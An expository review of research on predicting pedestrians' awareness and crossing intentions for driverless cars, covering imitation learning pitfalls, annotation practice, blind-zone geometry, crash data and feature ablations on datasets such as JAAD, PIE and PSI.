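*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) still describes causal confusion as a hazard. Guo and colleagues add a small network to a robot whose main model stays fixed. Whenever a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the main model proposed. If it also receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel the proposal, but it then has to learn the operator's whole action by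 itself, which is far harder than learning a correction. Guo and colleagues prove that cancelling the proposal in this way solves the training problem exactly, so more data cannot rule it out. They therefore removed the proposed action from the inputs. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10 to 53 percent.

### Context that comes out over time

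A driver who does not know how slippery the road is can find out by braking gently. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when an imitator can discover hidden context in this way. In their simplest test, one of five levers is correct for the whole session, and the expert knows which. The imitator is told after each pull whether it was right, but this feedback is sometimes false. It can still work out the correct lever by trying them, unless the feedback is false exactly half the time and so carries no information.

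Programs trained only on recordings of the expert often failed to find the correct lever. They picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 pulls they were still right only one time in five. In the recordings, a past pull is good evidence about the correct lever because the expert made it. When the program acts alone, the past pulls are its own guesses, but it still treats them as the expert's.

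Suppose, for illustration, that the expert pulls the correct lever 90 percent of the time and the feedback is false 30 percent of the time. The program pulls a lever at random and is told that it was wrong. The chance that this lever is correct was 20 percent before the pull and should now be about 10 percent. But if the program mistakes its own pull for the expert's, it starts from 90 percent, and the negative feedback lowers this only to 79 percent. It then pulls the same lever again and treats that pull as further evidence that the lever is correct.

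Programs that practised during training, with corrections from the expert or in a simulator, did not have this problem. They matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The proof requires that the history eventually reveals the context and that the imitator can recover from early mistakes. It concerns long-run average performance, so mistakes at the start do not count.

Slippery roads and local driving habits may well meet these conditions. The encounter with the small child in front of the truck does not, because it lasts a few seconds and a mistake cannot be undone.

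Some influences are hidden from the expert too, such as a gust that pushes the car sideways. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat these separately from context that only the expert sees. They use earlier parts of the recording as an instrument, the statistical term for a quantity that is related to the imitator's present inputs but not to the present disturbance. This keeps the disturbance from distorting what the program learns. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

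### A teacher's knowledge during training

Developers often have information during training that the car will not have on the road. For example, an experienced driver could watch the recordings and point out that the man in the hood has not noticed the car. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called this privileged information. Ordinary training uses pairs (x, y) of an input and an answer. Their method uses triples (x, x*, y), where x* is the teacher's extra knowledge, but the finished program must predict y from x alone. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the paper, gives a medical example in which x is a patient's current symptoms, x* is how the symptoms developed over the first three months, and y is the result of treatment after a year.

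The extra knowledge can speed up learning by showing which examples are exceptional, so that the program doesn't adjust its rule to fit them. A program's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, but with a good teacher it can shrink in proportion to 1/n. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that the program might then need only 1,000 examples to learn what would otherwise take a million.

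In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue that the proofs that privileged information helps learning rest on conditions that are seldom met or hard to check. They also repeated an experiment from *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, by Lopez-Paz, Vapnik and colleagues (2015). With 200 examples, the teacher's knowledge raised accuracy from 87 to 95 percent, but with 2,000 examples the program reached 95 percent without it. Privileged information brought no improvement on four real datasets from fields such as online shopping and healthcare.

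Privileged information, such as a teacher's remarks during training, can make up for a poor label but not for context that the image lacks. If the finished model receives only boxes, remarks about hoods can help it reach the average of 1.9 percent sooner, but it cannot do better than that average. If it receives the picture, the remarks may teach it to take the hood into account.

Language-model developers have recently taken up the idea. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a method in which one copy of a model, the teacher, sees the solution to a problem and grades, word by word, the attempt of another copy, the student, which doesn't see it. Robert and Qader warn that a teacher that knows too much leads the student to rely on information it will not have later. *DOPD* (2026) compared kinds of hint and found that giving the final answer left models worse off than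 giving no hint. For models that work with images, the most useful hint was a set of boxes with object names, which raised scores by 4.2 and 7.2 points. Plain labels like those in driving datasets evidently have some value as hints, even though they leave out so much.

The best evidence about driving comes from *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025). In the driving simulator CARLA, developers usually train a network to imitate an expert program that has access to everything in the simulation, including pedestrians outside the view of the network's cameras. The network therefore has to copy braking whose cause is missing from its camera images. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to what the cameras could show, and made it drive more cautiously in the dark, in heavy rain and at junctions. The expert drove as well as before, while the network's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a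 set of long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on a set of short ones. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from hiding unseen pedestrians from the expert. Developers could try something similar with human drivers by having them drive from the car's camera feed.

### What more data can and cannot cure

More recordings of the same kind reduce random error. If the data include hoods, and drivers sometimes keep their speed for reasons unrelated to the danger, enough encounters will reveal the risk, though rare combinations may require millions. Developers can reduce that number by searching their recordings for the situations they need.

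If drivers always slow down for hooded pedestrians, no quantity of recordings can show what would have happened if they had not. Recordings also cannot show which of two things that always occur together is the cause. Answering such questions requires changing one thing and observing the result. Driving at hooded pedestrians without slowing is too dangerous. A simulator allows it, but the result then depends on how the simulated pedestrians behave, which programmers chose or a network learned from the same recordings. It is safer to study one step of the process, for example by asking hooded volunteers behind a barrier to press a button when they notice an approaching car.

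Other gaps need a sensor. A camera at road level, for instance, records the tail lights that a drone misses.

Some context will stay hidden whatever developers do. The man at the kerb may not have decided yet whether to cross. The average risk is then the best prediction anyone can make, and developers can only choose how cautious the car should be. In the invented example, a car that cannot detect hoods could slow down for everybody. If slowing makes no difference to the risk for bareheaded people, this would reduce conflicts from 19 to 10 per 1,000 encounters. A car that detects hoods would also have 10 conflicts, but it would slow down only 100 times instead of 1,000.

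## Studies of how drivers judge other people's awareness and how annotators record it

Drivers constantly have to judge whether a pedestrian at the kerb has noticed their car, which no sensor records. In an essay for Quartz, Sam Anthony, a co-founder of the software company Perceptive Automata, described filming a calm junction near his former laboratory at Harvard. In 30 seconds of video he counted more than 45 moments at which one person judged another's state of mind, such as "that person doesn't know I'm here." The count is informal, and Anthony's company sold software for making these judgments, but it suggests how common they are.

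### What pedestrians show a driver

Two people have joint attention when they attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018), a review of earlier research, treats crossing the road as a negotiation that depends on joint attention. Pedestrians often look for eye contact or a signal before they step out, to make sure the driver has seen them.

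Pedestrians also respond to signs that a driver is not paying attention. Rasouli's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Context in Understanding and Predicting Pedestrian Behavior* (2020), describes an experiment by Lagström and Lundgren in which the real driver sat out of sight at a steering wheel on the right, while someone in the usual driver's seat posed as the driver. When the car was stopping and he made eye contact, every pedestrian crossed. When he was on the phone, 20 percent did not cross, and when he was reading a newspaper or the seat was empty, 60 percent did not. Adults evidently take account of what a driver can see, but the small child in front of the truck may not.

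Rasouli's own studies are observational. His group made the JAAD dataset from 346 short clips, taken from about 240 hours of driving in North America and Europe. His first study examined 776 pedestrians, most of them from those clips. Only 44 percent signalled anything to the driver, even counting a step into the road or a change of pace as a signal. Excluding signals that only responded to the car, such as slowing down to let it pass, the share was 20 percent. Gestures and nods made up 25 of the 387 signals, and most of the hand gestures expressed thanks. A pedestrian waved the driver on in only three cases.

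A driver can infer more from the lack of a signal in some places than in others. Again leaving out mere reactions, 36 percent of pedestrians signalled where there was no marked crossing, but only 4 percent did so at a traffic light or stop sign, where they expected the driver to obey the rules.

Looking was far more common, and in the second study about 90 percent of pedestrians looked towards the traffic before crossing, some for a second or longer and others with a quick glance. Rasouli compared whether pedestrians looked with the time to collision, which is the car's distance divided by its speed. A car 28 metres away at 50 km/h is about 2 seconds from the pedestrian. Nobody in the sample crossed without looking when the time to collision was under 2 seconds, and it was over 10 seconds in more than half of the crossings where the pedestrian didn't look. So people who don't look usually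 have time to spare. But the most important case is a pedestrian who steps out in front of a close car without looking, and a few hundred crossings are too few to show how often that happens.

Rasouli recorded what pedestrians did, but he did not ask them what they had noticed or ask the drivers what they had concluded. His studies therefore show which clues drivers could use, but not which ones they do use.

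### Why head direction can mislead

Rasouli's examples show that head direction, the obvious clue to awareness, can be unreliable. One pedestrian checks the traffic with a barely visible turn of the head, while another turns her whole body. A pedestrian who faces the road may be watching the traffic light rather than the cars. In a group, the people at the front tend to look and the rest follow, so someone at the back with her head down may be relying on their check. One man steps out without regard to what the driver is doing because he can see that the car is in a queue and will have to stop.

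A pedestrian's look is also not enough to predict what they will do next. At places without a traffic light, most pedestrians who looked and then crossed did so after the driver had slowed down or stopped.

Whether someone is aware of a car also depends on what happened a moment earlier. In the Quartz essay, Anthony recalls a psychological test in which children watch a doll called Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Another doll then moves the marble. To answer correctly that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to understand that people learn only what they are in a position to notice, and that they keep their beliefs when they go away. Similarly, the man at the kerb may have seen the car three seconds ago and then turned round. A single image of his back would look the same if he had never seen it, but video may show the difference.

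Rasouli remarks that in heavy rain or snow, a hood or umbrella can limit a pedestrian's view of the road and also hides the face, so the driver has trouble telling whether the pedestrian is paying attention. Rasouli did not measure either effect.

### What experience adds

Psychologists study drivers' anticipation with hazard perception tests. Viewers watch a film shot from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they notice a hazard developing. Britain's driving exam has included such a test since 2002. Experienced drivers often respond sooner than novices, but some studies have found no difference. One likely reason is that two people can notice the same thing but disagree about whether it warrants pressing the button.

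David Crundall's *Hazard Prediction Discriminates Between Novice and Experienced Drivers* (2016) describes a test in which a film cuts to black just as a hazard begins to develop, and the viewer has to say what happens next. Experienced drivers do better than novices.

*Using Eye Movements to Evaluate Effects of Driver Age on Risk Perception in a Driving Simulator* (Pradhan and colleagues, 2005) includes a simulated scene similar to the one with the truck and the child. A parked truck blocked the view of part of a pedestrian crossing, and novices aged 16 and 17 were less likely than older drivers to look towards the place where somebody might walk out. Nobody was visible there, so drivers who looked were using their knowledge of what trucks hide. The groups differed in age as well as experience, so the study cannot separate the effects of practice and maturity. It does suggest that a record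 of where experienced drivers look contains knowledge they might never put into words.

### Getting experts to say more

An expert driver asked to list her rules will probably repeat the driving manual. Gary Klein and colleagues developed a better way to question experts, the critical decision method, in studies of fire commanders, and published it in 1989. The interviewer asks the expert to describe one real incident in which her skill made a difference. Together they then go back over it, build a timeline and mark the points at which she judged or decided something. For each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected, what else she considered doing, and what a beginner might have missed. A driver who at first says only that the man in the hood "looked risky" may remember, when asked what would have reassured her, that he never glanced up from his phone.

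The method can bring out knowledge that is missing from textbooks. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used it in 1993 with nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before tests confirmed it, and some of the signs they described were not in the medical literature of the time.

Interviews like these work well for what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could state if they realised that someone needed it. They are less reliable for clues that the expert never consciously noticed, such as the weight on the man's front foot. She may also give reasons that she thought of only afterwards. An experimenter can instead test a clue by hiding it, for example by blurring the man's feet. If viewers then change their answers, the feet affected their judgement, even if no one mentioned them.

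### Asking a crowd what a pedestrian knows

Perceptive Automata built its training data from people's predictions of what road users would do, and did not need them to explain those predictions. Axios' *Self-driving cars need to be better mind readers* (2019) reports that the company's researchers took recordings of cars meeting pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, blurred or covered part of each image, and asked groups of people what the person in it was about to do. The researchers repeated this hundreds of thousands of times.

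The company's patent, *System and method of predicting human interaction with vehicles* (2023), describes the procedure in more detail. Software takes a few frames of video, draws a box around one person and plays the frames in a loop. Observers, whom the company can recruit through a crowdsourcing website, imagine they are driving. They rate, for instance, how likely it is that the person knows the car is there, or means to move into its path before it arrives. The software then calculates summary statistics for each clip's ratings, such as their average and spread, and a network learns to predict these statistics from the images.

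The benefit of keeping the spread is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Suppose that 30 of 100 observers think the man in the hood has noticed the car. A majority vote would turn this into the label "unaware" and discard the other 30 answers. A network can instead learn the share itself. If s is the share of observers who answer yes and q is the network's output, the loss

−[s ln q + (1 − s) ln(1 − q)]

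is smallest when q = s, here 0.30. Ratings on a scale carry more information. If ten people all rate the man's awareness as 3 out of 5, the average is the same as when five people choose 1 and five choose 5, but in the second case the observers have read the scene in two incompatible ways, and a cautious car should probably allow for both.

This comes close to the way around Polanyi's paradox, but it still uses some guidelines. According to the patent, the observers first read instructions that include examples of appropriate responses, so the instruction writer's views can influence the answers.

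Anthony, in *Autonomous vehicle progress is stalling because AI sees pedestrians as black boxes*, compares the trained software to having 500 people in the car and asking them all whether a pedestrian wants to cross. He gives no results. The patent describes testing the model's accuracy by how well it predicts people's ratings of clips it was not trained on, which measures agreement with observers, not pedestrians. If nearly all observers wrongly assume that a man facing the car has seen it, a model that makes the same mistake will score well. To check the observers' ratings, researchers would have to ask the pedestrians.

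Perceptive Automata offered its estimates of awareness and intention as inputs for other companies' driving software, but it found too few customers. It shut down in 2022 after raising about $20 million, as Crowe reported in *Perceptive Automata shuts down after funding dries up* (2022). The closure doesn't show whether the method worked. Anthony's explanation was that developers of driverless cars had large prediction teams and wanted to solve the problem themselves, though he added that someone at one of those developers might say his company had not provided enough value.

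### Judgments with reasons attached

*PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a public dataset that records both people's judgments and their reasons. The videos come from a study in which 110 drivers had cameras in their own cars for a year and met pedestrians more than 70,000 times. In over 3,000 of these encounters, the car and the pedestrian were at some moment on course to collide if neither changed speed or direction. The researchers selected 196 of those encounters at random.

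The 74 annotators were aged 19 to 77, and all held US driving licences. Between 9 and 24 of them worked on each 15-second video. The video paused when the pedestrian came into view, and the annotators chose "cross", "not cross" or "not sure" to record whether they thought the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car before it arrived. They then went through the rest of the video frame by frame. Whenever they changed their minds, they marked the frame and explained why, answering separate questions about the pedestrian, other road users, the pedestrian's goal, the road and social norms. Annotators for PIE, an earlier dataset, had judged intention at only one moment in each video, so their labels don't show whether it changed during the encounter.

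The dataset contains more than 987,000 estimates of intention, one per annotator per frame. But an estimate stays the same until the annotator changes it, so the annotators made only 5,773 separate judgments, each covering an average of about 170 frames, or nearly six seconds.

Each judgment comes with about 250 characters of explanation. In one video, annotators inferred that a pedestrian meant to cross because she made eye contact with the driver and gestured. The separate questions probably draw out points that people would otherwise leave unsaid. They may also prompt an annotator to give a reason about social norms when she had not been thinking about them. Researchers could use the judgments and reasons for the same scenes to try to measure for driving the gap that Spangher and colleagues measured for texts.

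### What disagreement among annotators means

Jing and colleagues define disagreement at a given moment as 1 minus the share of annotators who chose the most popular answer. If 9 of 20 annotators choose "cross", 7 choose "not cross" and 4 are not sure, disagreement is 1 − 9/20, or 55 percent. In over 58 percent of the scenes, disagreement averaged below 20 percent over the whole video. In more than 30 percent of them, however, it exceeded 50 percent at some point, meaning that no answer had a majority.

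Jing and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between individuals, which could mean several things that call for different remedies. Some annotators may have understood the question differently, in which case clearer instructions would help. One annotator in ten may have spotted the man's earphones, and a majority vote would then throw away the best answer. Or the video may not contain the answer, in which case even better annotators would still disagree.

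Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone, but they could with further tests. If the same people see the same video a month later and answer differently, much of the disagreement is noise. If one person's explanation persuades the others, she had probably seen something they missed. Agreement does not prove that the answers are correct, since nobody asked the pedestrians what they had intended. What the pedestrians did next is only a partial check, because one who meant to cross may have stayed where he was because the car did not slow down.

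Using the annotators' disagreement in training helped a little. Jing and colleagues trained a network to predict, from half a second of video, whether annotators thought the pedestrian intended to cross. Its accuracy rose from 60.3 to 61.7 percent when they used the disagreement scores to give uncertain cases less weight, and to 63.1 percent when the network also learned from the written reasons. But the average of its accuracies on "cross" and "not cross", which corrects for one answer being more common, hardly changed, from 62.3 to 62.5 percent. The test set contained only about 39 videos.

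Reducing the influence of scenes that people disagree about also has a drawback, because those may be the scenes where a driver most needs to be careful. Perceptive Automata's method keeps them and trains the network to predict the disagreement.

### What annotators are told

Commercial labelling seldom resembles either project. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in the Swedish automotive industry: three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation firm. One interviewee was less worried about boxes a few pixels off than about the same type of object being classed differently from one image to the next. Hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently. Another pointed out that guidelines often do not specify whether an unsure annotator should guess or mark the object as unclear. Time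 limits can be as short as 20 seconds per image, which leaves annotators little time to consider what a pedestrian has noticed.

Consistency between annotations came first in a vote on annotation problems at a workshop with 25 people from the industry, but by only one vote. It received five of the 31 votes (16 percent), and three other problems received four each.

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, analysed the same interviews to study how such systems are specified. Annotators at one company had to label whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane, and were confused when the car itself was changing lanes. Another interviewee asked how anyone could establish that a dataset contained enough variety of children, and not just enough children. A third explained that a requirement for the whole system passes through several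 teams before it becomes an instruction to annotators, and that things easily get lost on the way. For example, a requirement to slow down for people who have not noticed the car could become an instruction to draw a box around every pedestrian.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. A machine-learning expert at a supplier told them that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things. Another interviewee said that annotators differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only visible parts. For the child in front of the truck, one annotator might draw a box around her head, and another around the space where her whole body must be. If they knew that the labels were meant to help a car keep clear of half-hidden children, they could at least ask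 which box would serve that purpose.

Longer guidelines are only a partial remedy. One interviewee considered it contradictory to want guidelines that are concise and also cover every case, and another found that each attempt to specify rare cases uncovered more exceptions. This is consistent with Dreyfus's views. Annotation is also badly paid, so it does not attract people with expert knowledge, and annotators skip difficult scenes to meet their quotas. The interviewees' suggestions included explaining the context to annotators, letting them consult experts about unclear cases, and paying bonuses for quality.

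In a companion paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues sort annotation errors into 18 types, including "lack of purpose knowledge". Both papers rely on the same interviewees, so this does not confirm the earlier finding. The researchers dropped error types that came up three times or fewer, so the list favours common errors over rare ones that might be more dangerous.

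These interviews are good evidence that people in the industry regard unclear guidelines as a problem, but weak evidence about how well the resulting models perform, because they record what people at a few firms reported and the researchers did not measure any models. The remark about annotators who do not know the purpose of their work came from the engineering side, not from an annotator. An experiment could test whether knowing the purpose affects model performance by having two groups of annotators label the same videos, with only one group knowing what the labels were for. Researchers would then train the same network on each set of labels and compare the results on scenes with hooded or half-hidden pedestrians.

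## Giving prediction models explicit context features

Observers can rate what a pedestrian knows only in clips they are shown, so a car on the road needs another way to estimate it. One way is to compute a context feature, a named input such as "the pedestrian can see the car", and give it to the prediction model along with the image. The model then does not have to learn from examples that hoods and parked trucks block people's view.

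### Whether the man at the kerb can see the car

The car's software estimates where the man is standing and which way his face points. It then draws a line from his head to the car and measures the angle θ between that line and the direction of his face. The car is within his field of view if θ is smaller than w, the angle he can see to either side.

The usual textbook figure for w is about 100 degrees with the eyes straight ahead, although people make out little more than movement near the edge. Suppose a hood cuts this to 60 degrees. The man can then see a car 80 degrees off the line of his face when he is bareheaded but not when his hood is up. Rasouli pointed out that hoods limit the view but did not measure by how much, so the 60 degrees is an assumption, and the true figure must differ between jackets. Measuring a few volunteers with a protractor would give a better estimate.

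The software will misjudge the direction of the face to some extent, so its output should be a probability. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the probability that the car is in view is about

Φ((w − θ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. With σ at 20 degrees, this gives Φ(1) = 0.84 for a bareheaded man and Φ(−1) = 0.16 for a hooded one. If the software is 90 percent sure that he is wearing a hood, it combines the two as 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.84, or about 0.23. Finally, it checks whether a parked vehicle stands on the line between his head and the car. A 10 percent chance of that lowers the result to about 0.2.

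A man may fail to notice a car he can see because he is reading his phone. He may also know about a car he cannot see, because he heard it or saw it before he turned away. The software can allow for an earlier sighting by repeating the calculation over the last few seconds of video.

### What a driver cannot see over a hood

A similar calculation applies to the truck's driver and the small child. The driver's line of sight over the front edge of the truck's hood continues down to the road, and this makes two similar triangles. If the driver's eye is at height E, and the edge is at height h and a distance d ahead of the eye, the nearest visible point on the ground is at a distance from the eye of

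D = dE / (E − h).

If the eye is 1.6 m above the ground and the hood's edge is 1.2 m high and 2 m ahead, D is 8 m, so the hood hides the ground for 6 m beyond its edge. With the edge at 0.9 m, D is about 4.6 m and the hidden strip is 2.6 m long.

A driver can see a standing child at some distances where the hood hides the ground under her feet. If her height is c, the hood hides her completely only when she is within d(h − c)/(E − h) of its edge. For a child 1 m tall in front of the higher hood, that distance is 1 m. Over the lower hood, the driver can always see at least the top of her head, though he may not recognise it as a child's.

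Small errors in E or h can change D considerably because the formula divides by E − h, which is only 0.4 m for the higher hood. If the driver's eye is at 1.5 m instead of 1.6 m, D rises from 8 to 10 m. A driverless car can measure the truck's hood with lidar, but it can only estimate the driver's height.

Even so, the calculation does without the recordings of trucks pulling out towards children that are so hard to find.

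### Blind zones in crash records

The geometry shows what drivers cannot see, but not how often this leads to a crash. In *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, Hu and Cicchino (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used police records from seven states to study crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian aged 16 or over. They compared turning vehicles with vehicles going straight ahead, whose drivers can usually see a pedestrian from further away. If poor visibility contributes to crashes, vehicles with large blind zones should make up a larger share of the turning crashes than of the straight-ahead ones.

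Poorer visibility was associated with left-turn crashes. The main measure was the share of ground hidden from the driver within an 18 m quarter circle at the vehicle's left front corner. When this share exceeded 30 percent, the odds that a crash was a left-turn crash rather than a straight-ahead one were 75 percent higher than when it was 20 percent or less. A narrow view between the windscreen pillars raised these odds by 50 percent. The measure closest to the hood calculation is the distance from the driver's eye to the nearest visible ground in front. Distances over 9 m raised the odds by 35 percent compared with distances up to 6 m.

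For right turns, the researchers found no significant association with any measure of visibility. In a preprint of the study with the same title, Hu and Cicchino (2025) offer two explanations. In an earlier simulation, pedestrians were hardly ever in a blind zone during right turns. Drivers turning right also tend to watch for traffic from the left, so they may hit people they could have seen if they had looked. The preprint's data included 575 right-turn crashes and 1,539 left-turn crashes, so a modest effect would be harder to detect for right turns, but the estimates were small and several were in the opposite direction from the one expected.

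The preprint also gives measurements to compare with the worked example. For a man of average height, the nearest visible ground was 9.5 m from the eye in the average pickup and 7.2 m in the average car. For a woman 150 cm tall, the distances were 11.3 m and 8.1 m. Raising the hood edge by 30 cm added about 1.6 m for the man, roughly half of what the triangles predict. This is probably because drivers also sit higher in vehicles with taller hoods, whereas the worked example keeps the eye at the same height.

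The study supports giving a model information about what other drivers can see, at least when they are turning left. It provides little evidence about the small child, because it excluded everyone under 16 and did not examine vehicles pulling away from a standstill. Most of the vehicles studied were also older models.

### Adding and removing features

In an ablation, researchers train a model with and without a feature to test whether the feature improves its predictions. Most ablations of pedestrian prediction models use JAAD and PIE, two datasets that Rasouli and his colleagues recorded. York University lists 495 pedestrians in JAAD who cross the road and 191 who do not. PIE has more than six hours of video from Toronto, with 1,842 pedestrians, and records the speed of the car carrying the camera. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos,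 2021) set the usual test on these datasets. A model takes about half a second of video of a pedestrian and predicts whether the person will cross one to two seconds later.

The most informative of the older ablations used other data. Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, recorded 74 hours of driving in southern Germany for the engineering company Bosch. They extracted the paths of 93,162 pedestrians, about 5,500 of them actors whom they had asked to walk around realistically, and had people label head and body direction for 9,438. They measured how often a model foresaw that a pedestrian would be in the zone just ahead of the car, which extended as far as the car would travel in three seconds. To make the comparison fair, they fixed the rate of false alarms, at 2.5 percent for predictions one second ahead and up to 15 percent for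 four seconds. The percentages of cases that the models foresaw were:

| Inputs | 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past movement | 96.1 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Movement, head and body direction | 97.7 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 84.6 |
| Movement and map | 97.9 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Movement, map, head and body direction | 98.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 93.4 |

A pedestrian's past movement is nearly enough to predict their path one second ahead. For predictions four seconds ahead, a map of pavements and zebra crossings helps far more than knowing which way the pedestrian faces. Adding head and body direction to a model that already had the map did not significantly improve predictions three or four seconds ahead, though Herman and colleagues caution that they may have had too few labels to detect an improvement.

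Newer experiments had similar results. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) describes a model that receives no images, only the pedestrian's bounding box, the car's motion and a list of attributes that people had annotated, including gaze, nods, hand gestures, traffic lights and the number of lanes. On the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels, the model was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent without the attributes for the pedestrian's behaviour and 60 percent with the bounding box alone. On PIE, removing the behaviour attributes lowered accuracy by only 2 points, from 90 to 88 percent, while removing the car's motion lowered it by 7.

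*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) reports how removing features affected a model's predictions on PSI, the dataset with written reasons. Predictions were scored by F1, which penalises both missed crossings and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. F1 was 0.90 with all features, 0.88 without the gaze features, and 0.75 without the features that describe the situation.

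The latest ablation tests predictions made further ahead, because a surprised driver needs about 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from ordinary town speeds. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) found that four seconds before the event, 73 percent of the PIE pedestrians who went on to cross had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37 percent of those who did not. Movement towards the road was a much weaker clue at that point, seen in 38 percent of those who crossed and 30 percent of those who did not.

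They then prompted a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and answers questions about pictures or video, to check seven cues before predicting. With none of the cues in the prompt, its AUC at four seconds was 0.60, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.72 with only the question about head and gaze, and 0.78 with all seven cues. With all the cues except head and gaze, it was 0.79, so that cue is useful by itself but seems redundant when the others are included.

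The question about the head adds no information, because the head is in the picture whether or not the prompt mentions it. The experiment therefore measures the value of pointing it out. The researchers also shrank the frames so much that a distant pedestrian covered only a few pixels. They trained each version once, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful.

A better reason not to dismiss head direction is that all these scores are averages. In most encounters, the map and the pedestrian's movement already make the outcome fairly clear. Pedestrians rarely step out without having seen the car, so a feature that prevented every resulting collision could leave the average almost unchanged.

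### Why the car's own speed predicts so well

In Vinkestijn and You's experiment, the speed of the recording car was the only cue that the others could not replace. Removing it lowered the AUC at four seconds from 0.78 to 0.70. Unlike the other cues, the speed was new information for the model, which received it as a sentence.

An earlier review suggests that this has drawbacks. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested five networks on PIE by shuffling one input at a time among pedestrians in similar situations. Shuffling the bounding boxes lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, the car's speed by 5.1, the image around the pedestrian by 4.7 and body pose by 1.3. A model given only the car's speed still reached an AUC of 0.83.

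Human drivers slow down for people they think will cross, so in data recorded with a human driving, the car's speed partly reflects the driver's judgment, though it has little direct connection to what the pedestrian is thinking. A model that uses speed is partly relying on that judgment, much like the network in de Haan and colleagues' example that relied on the brake light. In a driverless car, the speed comes from the car's own decisions. If the car has failed to slow down, the model may therefore predict that the pedestrian will not cross.

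Azarmi and colleagues found errors that fit this explanation. In 17 cases a pedestrian crossed although the car was accelerating, and the five networks recognised between 12 and 41 percent of them. In 28 cases the pedestrian crossed while the car had a green light, often because the car was turning into the road the pedestrian was crossing, and the networks recognised between 21 and 46 percent. Both groups are small, but correct predictions matter most in these encounters. The researchers propose replacing speed with how fast the distance between car and pedestrian shrinks. This measure describes the encounter better, but it still depends on how the driver behaved.

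### Looking closely at one road user

It is hard for a model to detect where a pedestrian is looking when he covers only a few pixels. In *Technically Speaking*, Buehler (2023) describes how Motional, a company that develops driverless taxis, addresses this problem. The car's main networks first find every object and track it from frame to frame. The software then cuts a small picture of each object out of the last several camera frames and passes these pictures to a second network. This network can report whether a vehicle has flashing blue lights, whether a person is directing traffic, or whether someone near a crossing is looking to cross or just talking to a friend. Its output goes to the software that predicts movements and plans the car's route.

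This fills one of the gaps in the hooded man's case, since the planning software receives more than a box and a class. Motional also searched its recordings for pictures the network was unsure about and had people label them, which is a sensible way to collect rare cases. But Buehler gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how well the network judged gaze. A picture cropped tightly around one person is also poorly suited to detecting a blocked line of sight, because whether the truck's driver can see the child depends on the positions of both.

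Petzold and colleagues at the University of Lübeck tried to represent everything a pedestrian sees. For *If you could see me through my eyes* (2022), they attached a virtual camera to the head of a simulated pedestrian in CARLA and recorded about 805,000 frames from 1,000 walks over a crossing. They trained networks to predict what the pedestrian would see next, up to about one second ahead. The predictions were good while the pedestrian looked straight ahead and got worse whenever he turned his head or somebody appeared beside him.

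The researchers wanted a car to reconstruct this view from its own cameras, but left that step to future work. Their pedestrian followed a fixed script, looking left and then right at set times, and the simulator labelled every object in his view without error. The study therefore shows that a network can model a pedestrian's view, but not that doing so improves predictions about real people. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), a vision-language model also receives video from the pedestrian's viewpoint, with the direction of the pedestrian's gaze either written in degrees or drawn on the frames as a red dot.

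Gaze may be worth adding as a feature, because people's eyes usually turn before their heads do. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment with automated shuttles in which head direction reduced the error in a pedestrian's predicted final position by 3 percent, to 23 cm, and eye direction improved the prediction further. These gains are small, and a car 30 m away cannot track a pedestrian's eyes as a headset can.

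### When the car misjudges a feature

Many ablations use human-annotated features, so they measure how much a feature helps prediction when it is nearly always correct. Annotators supplied the gaze and gesture attributes in the 2025 model, and its developers have not yet tested it with software-estimated attributes. The annotators may also have watched the pedestrian cross before deciding whether a gesture meant anything, which would make their labels more informative than any a car could obtain.

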